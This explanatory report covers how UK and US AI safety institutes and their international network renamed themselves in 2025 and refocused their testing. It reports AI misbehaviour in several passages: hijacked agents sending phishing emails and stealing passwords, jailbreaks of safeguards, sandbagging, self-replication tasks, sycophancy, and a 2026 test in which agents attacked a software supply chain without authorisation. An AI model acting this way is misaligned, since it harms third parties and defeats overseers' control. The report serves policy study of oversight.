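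Chen and colleagues describe chatbots for health information as growing largely ahead of formal rules, even though healthcare has strict regulators. General-purpose models don't go through the review that a medical product needs before sale, although OpenAI estimates that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. California passed a law in October 2025 that bans AI companies from implying that a chatbot's advice comes from a licensed professional. The law may stop some people from trusting a chatbot too much, but it doesn't improve the advice.

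OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published the next month, tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The product recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. In some cases involving a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised the patient to get checked within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to change its advice if the patient's family or friends had played down the symptoms.

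In the German experiment, ChatGPT's advice made people too cautious about minor problems, whereas ChatGPT Health was often not cautious enough about serious ones. The cases and methods differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that products from the same company will make the same mistakes.

Companies have not made up for the lack of regulation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a 2026 study, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 evaluations by outsiders. It found that developers' coverage of subjects such as bias, privacy and labour was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on environmental impact was declining.

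### Which harms can testers measure before release?

The test of ChatGPT Health needed no patients, so OpenAI or a regulator could have run one like it before the launch. Many other societal harms are also partly measurable in advance. The table gives examples at each of Weidinger and colleagues' three layers:

| Harm | Test of the model or product | Study with users | Evidence from wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
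| False information | How often it gets facts wrong | Whether readers believe the errors | Trust in the news |
| Bad medical advice | Accuracy on written cases | What people decide to do | Prescriptions, tests and waiting times |
| Unfair hiring | Scores for matching CVs | Whether recruiters question the ranking | Who gets the jobs |
| Environmental damage | Energy used per answer | How many answers people ask for | Effects on local water and electricity |
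| Job losses | Which tasks it can do | How much faster people work with it | Employment and wages |

Testers can do the work in the first two columns before release if they have the time and the volunteers. Large user studies are possible. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots through the Google Health App. Two had a structured process for preparing someone for a doctor's appointment, and one had only minimal instructions. Clinicians found all three similarly safe but rated the structured versions as more thorough, and people who used those versions were more likely to feel prepared. Participants gave their views straight after the conversation, so the study can't show whether their appointments went better.

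The evidence in the last column appears only after release, and forecasts can only partly replace it. Job losses are mainly a matter for labour ministries, so it would be unfair to blame the institutes for not testing for them. It is fairer to criticise how little the institutes published on bias and unsafe advice, because they could have tested for both before release, as the UK institute's own study of career advice had shown.

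The Ada researchers' most practical proposal was for the UK institute to work with regulators to test particular products where people use them, starting with AI tools the government was trying out. This would combine the institute's technical skill with a regulator's knowledge of, say, how a hospital ward works, without requiring the institute to become an expert on every sector. It would be expensive, since the researchers put the cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year, roughly twice what Britain was spending on the institute.

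## Why did the institutes drop "safety" from their names in 2025, and what changed in their work?

The UK institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025, followed by the US institute in June and the international network of such institutes in December. Britain wanted to emphasise national security and crime. The US Commerce Secretary complained about regulation, and the network's members gave little explanation beyond wanting to keep up with the technology. The UK institute stopped working on bias but expanded its other research on AI in society, while the US institute began comparing Chinese models with American ones.

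### Britain chooses "security"

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. He belonged to the Labour government that had replaced Rishi Sunak's in July 2024. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He argued that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it, so security would help the economy grow. Several of his examples were crimes that had already happened, such as the theft of $25 million by people who used live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call.

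Kyle also said that the institute's staff were scientists and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". The same day, the UK government promised in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

This argument is only partly right. Politicians should decide how much unequal treatment the law tolerates, but scientists can test whether a model treats people unequally, as the institute did in its 2024 study of career advice. Its work on weapons also involves political judgement, because someone has to decide how much help for a would-be attacker is too much.

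Freedom of speech was an odd thing to rule out, because nobody had asked the institute to regulate speech. The closest part of its original remit was research on disinformation. In Paris that week, US Vice-President JD Vance had criticised European rules on online speech, so Kyle may have been thinking of the US government. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the renaming as part of a British effort to align with President Trump. That is plausible but unproven, and the institute had started narrowing its work on society in autumn 2024, before Trump took office.

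Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed to be working on loss of control. The press release gave that impression because its examples were weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. But Kyle said in his speech that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that governments had to avoid it "at all costs". The change therefore kept loss of control, which critics of the Bletchley summit had considered speculative, and removed the risk they cared about most.

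Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, that his department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination". Such a scheme might pay for a fairer hiring tool, but Kyle did not suggest that anyone in it would get to test the newest models before release, which was the institute's special advantage.

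Kyle also gave the institute new work. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office to study AI-enabled crime, including the production of child sexual abuse images. Kyle said reports of such AI-generated material to one British charity had quadrupled in a year. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and test models from any country, open or closed. It would share the test results with allies but not the public.

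### Was security the focus from the start?

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said the government had promised to tackle a wide range of harms through the institute, and he could not tell whether it still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against the technology. Kyle had defended the new focus as a way to build trust, and this warning was a good reply to him.

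The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. It argued that frontier models have security flaws, so using them in defence could endanger national security.

Before most critics had suggested that the institute was changing course, its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". This is consistent with the backgrounds of its early advisers, three of whom came from national security, and with most of its published tests, but not with its original remit. Sunak had said in 2023 that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, and Hogarth had called its first major project a "sociotechnical evaluation".

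Kyle similarly said that the institute's work "won't change". That was roughly true for the teams testing AI for cyber-attack and weapons risks. But bias had been part of the old remit, so critics could ask why the institute published so little on it. After the remit changed, ministers could reply that bias was no longer the institute's job.

### America objects to regulation

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint poorly described the US institute, which had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

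Lutnick kept the center within NIST and gave it a list of tasks:

| Task for CAISI | Compared with the US institute |
|---|---|
| Make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models | The same |
| Write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Similar, with more emphasis on security |
| Focus those tests on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Close to its published tests, but much narrower than its 2024 strategy |
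| Assess "adversary" AI, the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition | New |
| Look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems | New |
| Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international standards | New |

A backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets someone take control of a system or make it misbehave on a secret signal. Looking for one in a foreign model is normal security work. CAISI's task of arguing against burdensome foreign regulation of American models is harder to combine with testing, because if it finds a serious flaw in an American model, it gives foreign governments a reason to regulate that model.

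Lutnick's three examples of "demonstrable" risks don't follow from the standard of evidence the word seems to set. Researchers have repeatedly shown that software can discriminate, but it is much harder to show how far a chatbot helps a novice make a biological weapon. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argued that the word makes societal and psychological risks sound hypothetical, although such harms have been documented in systems already in use. She added that a risk stays speculative if nobody studies it. Her argument also applies to loss of control, another risk missing from Lutnick's list. But his three risks were only examples, so CAISI could study others without breaking its instructions.

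Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at the University of Nottingham, also reported that NIST told scientists working with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. This affects who does the testing, because a specialist in fairness is unlikely to apply for work that no longer mentions the subject.

### The network changes its name last

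The institutes had started their network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members came from nine countries and the European Commission: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, including joint exercises
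- shared ways to interpret test results
- inclusion of countries at all levels of development, by sharing information and technical tools

The members committed to very little. They "plan" to do all of this, and each of the four clauses includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". But they clearly wanted to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to minimise harm.

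The United States helped with the first joint test, of an open Meta model in autumn 2024, but according to Rachovitsa it took no part in the second or third. Britain co-led both. The third, which the UK institute published in July 2025, tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud as well as cybersecurity.

Rachovitsa also reported that the US and the UK had tried unsuccessfully to rename the network. The director of South Korea's institute said, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

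In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. It argued that trust in AI would help countries adopt it and create jobs. It did not mention risk, although the 2024 mission statement used the word "risks" seven times. The government didn't explain why members had changed their minds about the name. They may have wanted to keep the United States involved, and it remained a member, but no public evidence shows whether this was the reason.

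The network's new name, which drops the word "safety", describes a method rather than a purpose, so members can measure almost anything. In July 2026 they completed their first guide to good practice, which covers topics such as how to choose a test and how to make results comparable. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a paper by Singapore's institute on how to test whole AI systems rather than models. The institute recommended realistic test environments and data that represent actual use. Critics had wanted more of this kind of testing since 2023.

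### What each body dropped, kept and added

| | UK institute | US institute | International network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias and discrimination | Individual rights and most effects on society | "Safety" and "risk" from its public description |
| Continued | Weapons, cyber-attacks, safeguards and loss of control; parts of "societal impacts" as "societal resilience" and "human influence" | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Work on common testing methods |
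| Added | Criminal misuse; more research on how people and organisations use AI | Comparisons with Chinese models, a test of political content and opposition to foreign rules | A guide to good practice, and Britain as coordinator |

### Societal research under new labels in Britain

The UK institute set out its plans in May 2025, in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. It chose six areas of risk:

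| Area | Example of the work |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | More than 80 automated tests, with studies planned on whether AI helps people with little hacking skill |
| Dual-use science | Kept confidential |
| Criminal misuse | Checking whether models help with requests such as how to hide embezzlement from auditors |
| Autonomous systems | 50 tasks related to an AI system copying itself |
| Societal resilience | Interviews, case studies and observation of how organisations use AI |
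| Human influence | Experiments on persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots |

The institute planned to add tests of propensity to its work on autonomous systems, to find out whether models are inclined to preserve themselves or get round human controls. Its earlier published work had no such tests. It also planned to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If a model hides a dangerous skill this way, its developer may release it without the necessary safeguards.

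The British institute named societal resilience and human influence among its six priorities, so Rachovitsa overstated the change in Britain by writing that the two institutes now focused "only on security risks" and that the British agenda seemed to leave little room for those subjects. The British institute described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. It planned to concentrate on sectors where AI greatly affects people's lives, especially where they can't control or consent to its use. A tenant-screening program would fit that description if it used frontier AI.

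Her argument about vocabulary was more convincing. She noted that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material, and had removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability". Resilience is the ability of society as a whole to cope with a shock. Landlords' software can reject one ethnic group more often than another without weakening that ability, so a researcher looking for threats to resilience has little reason to investigate it.

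For example, the 2024 career study compared rich and poor teenagers, whereas the institute now planned to study whether advice on careers, health or relationships leaves users better or worse off. The new research is better in one respect, because it would follow what happens to real people. But if richer users gain from the advice and poorer ones lose, the average may show no harm.

In summer 2025 the institute again described risk much as its critics did. In the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, its societal resilience team wrote that the greatest risks from new technologies "rarely come from the technology itself". They come from how people deploy and adopt it. The team chose four problems to start with:

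- dependence on AI for critical decisions, for example in running an energy grid
- emotional dependence on chatbots, especially among young people
- fraud and other crime
- instability in financial markets when many AI agents trade with one another

It also wanted to monitor the labour market, education, healthcare and justice. Neither list included bias, though it is hard to study AI in the courts without encountering it.

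After dropping "safety" from its name, the AI Security Institute published research on how people use AI and how it affects them. According to its list of updates, staff published a large study in September 2025 of people who used AI to find political information, and another in *Science* that December on how chatbots persuade people. In February 2026 they released a pilot study, with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity on common office tasks. In April they found that the way users phrase their input affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They also analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what people use the agents for, which testing a single model could not show.

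Still, this was a minority of the institute's work. Among the posts it labelled by subject between the renaming and October 2026, 12 came under "Red Team" and 4 under "Human Influence". The count is rough because many posts have no label, but the imbalance is probably real. By February 2026, a programme led by the institute had also raised £27 million and awarded grants to 60 projects on AI alignment, which is research on how to make models do what people intend.

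The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of test results. Models' success rate on tasks related to self-replication rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Some models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when testers told them to, but the institute had seen no evidence that any tried to sandbag or copy itself spontaneously. It also reported that more people were using AI to research political issues and models were becoming more persuasive.

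Loss of control became much less hypothetical in 2026, when AI agents in one of the institute's routine cyber tests took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. The institute published an incident report, changed the security of its test systems, and investigated why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attacked a software supply chain. Kyle's 2025 decision to keep the subject looks sensible in retrospect. His decision to drop bias was not tested in a comparable way, because the institute had stopped looking for bias.

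### CAISI tests DeepSeek

CAISI's new priorities showed most clearly in its evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose free model had drawn wide attention before the Paris summit. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had required the center to study Chinese frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released that September, compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

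Some of the results were clearly about security. Tests of "agent hijacking" measured whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions it came across while doing a job for its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to do so than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

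DeepSeek's most secure model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The 8% figure depends on the method used. Kyle had said in Munich that every model the UK institute tested was vulnerable to such attacks, and in February 2026 the institute described an automated technique that worked against the best-defended systems. The American safeguards were therefore better at stopping casual misuse, but a skilled attacker could still get round them.

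Other results concerned trade more than risk. CAISI found that an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Lutnick drew both commercial and security conclusions, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests can be sound even if a minister uses them for advertising, but CAISI would be more credible if it published equally detailed comparisons in which American companies did badly.

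CAISI asked DeepSeek's models and American models politically sensitive questions and counted how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. CAISI used an expanded version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, and measured the average share of the party's talking points that its answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

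This information is useful to a newspaper or school choosing a model. The test also measures bias and misinformation, which Kyle had said scientists should not judge and which critics had wanted governments to study more. CAISI could run it because Lutnick had listed "malign foreign influence" as a security threat. That focus on foreign influence also limits the test. The American models answered the same questions about Chinese narratives, so their low scores don't show whether they favour the American government's views or treat job applicants of different races unequally.

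CAISI continued to measure how far Chinese models were behind American ones. In 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models across five fields, including cyber skills and mathematics. The UK institute looked only at cyber skills and estimated that leading open models, including a version of DeepSeek V4, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Both estimates can be right because they measure different things. But a minister deciding how long defenders have to prepare would get a different answer from each institute, which is a good reason to have more than one.

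### CAISI's role in 2026

Apart from these public reports, CAISI was still testing American models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. CAISI also had agreements with more companies than the US institute had in 2024, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed.

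However, the center had little influence on decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the center was only peripherally involved when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and when it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, although a study of the Chinese model Kimi K3, done jointly with the UK institute, still came out in July.

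The US center also had little money. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million government loan, for a total of about $15 million. It reported that the UK institute still received almost six times as much and employed more than three times as many people. AP also reported in November that officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that politics would influence the findings, while others hoped that closeness to the president would bring more money.

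Part of the work moved to the security agencies. An executive order in June 2026 set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The White House finalised a separate voluntary testing framework in August, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. The US institute's founders had hoped that public science would make AI safer, but outsiders now had much less of it to check.

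Loss of control returned to the center's published work that October. By then Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (SI), and CAISI had become CAISSI. It joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the practices address "SI control incidents", in which an agent exceeds its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. An unauthorised payment would count if the agent made it on its own initiative, but not if a hacker tricked the agent into making it. The agencies advised companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them.
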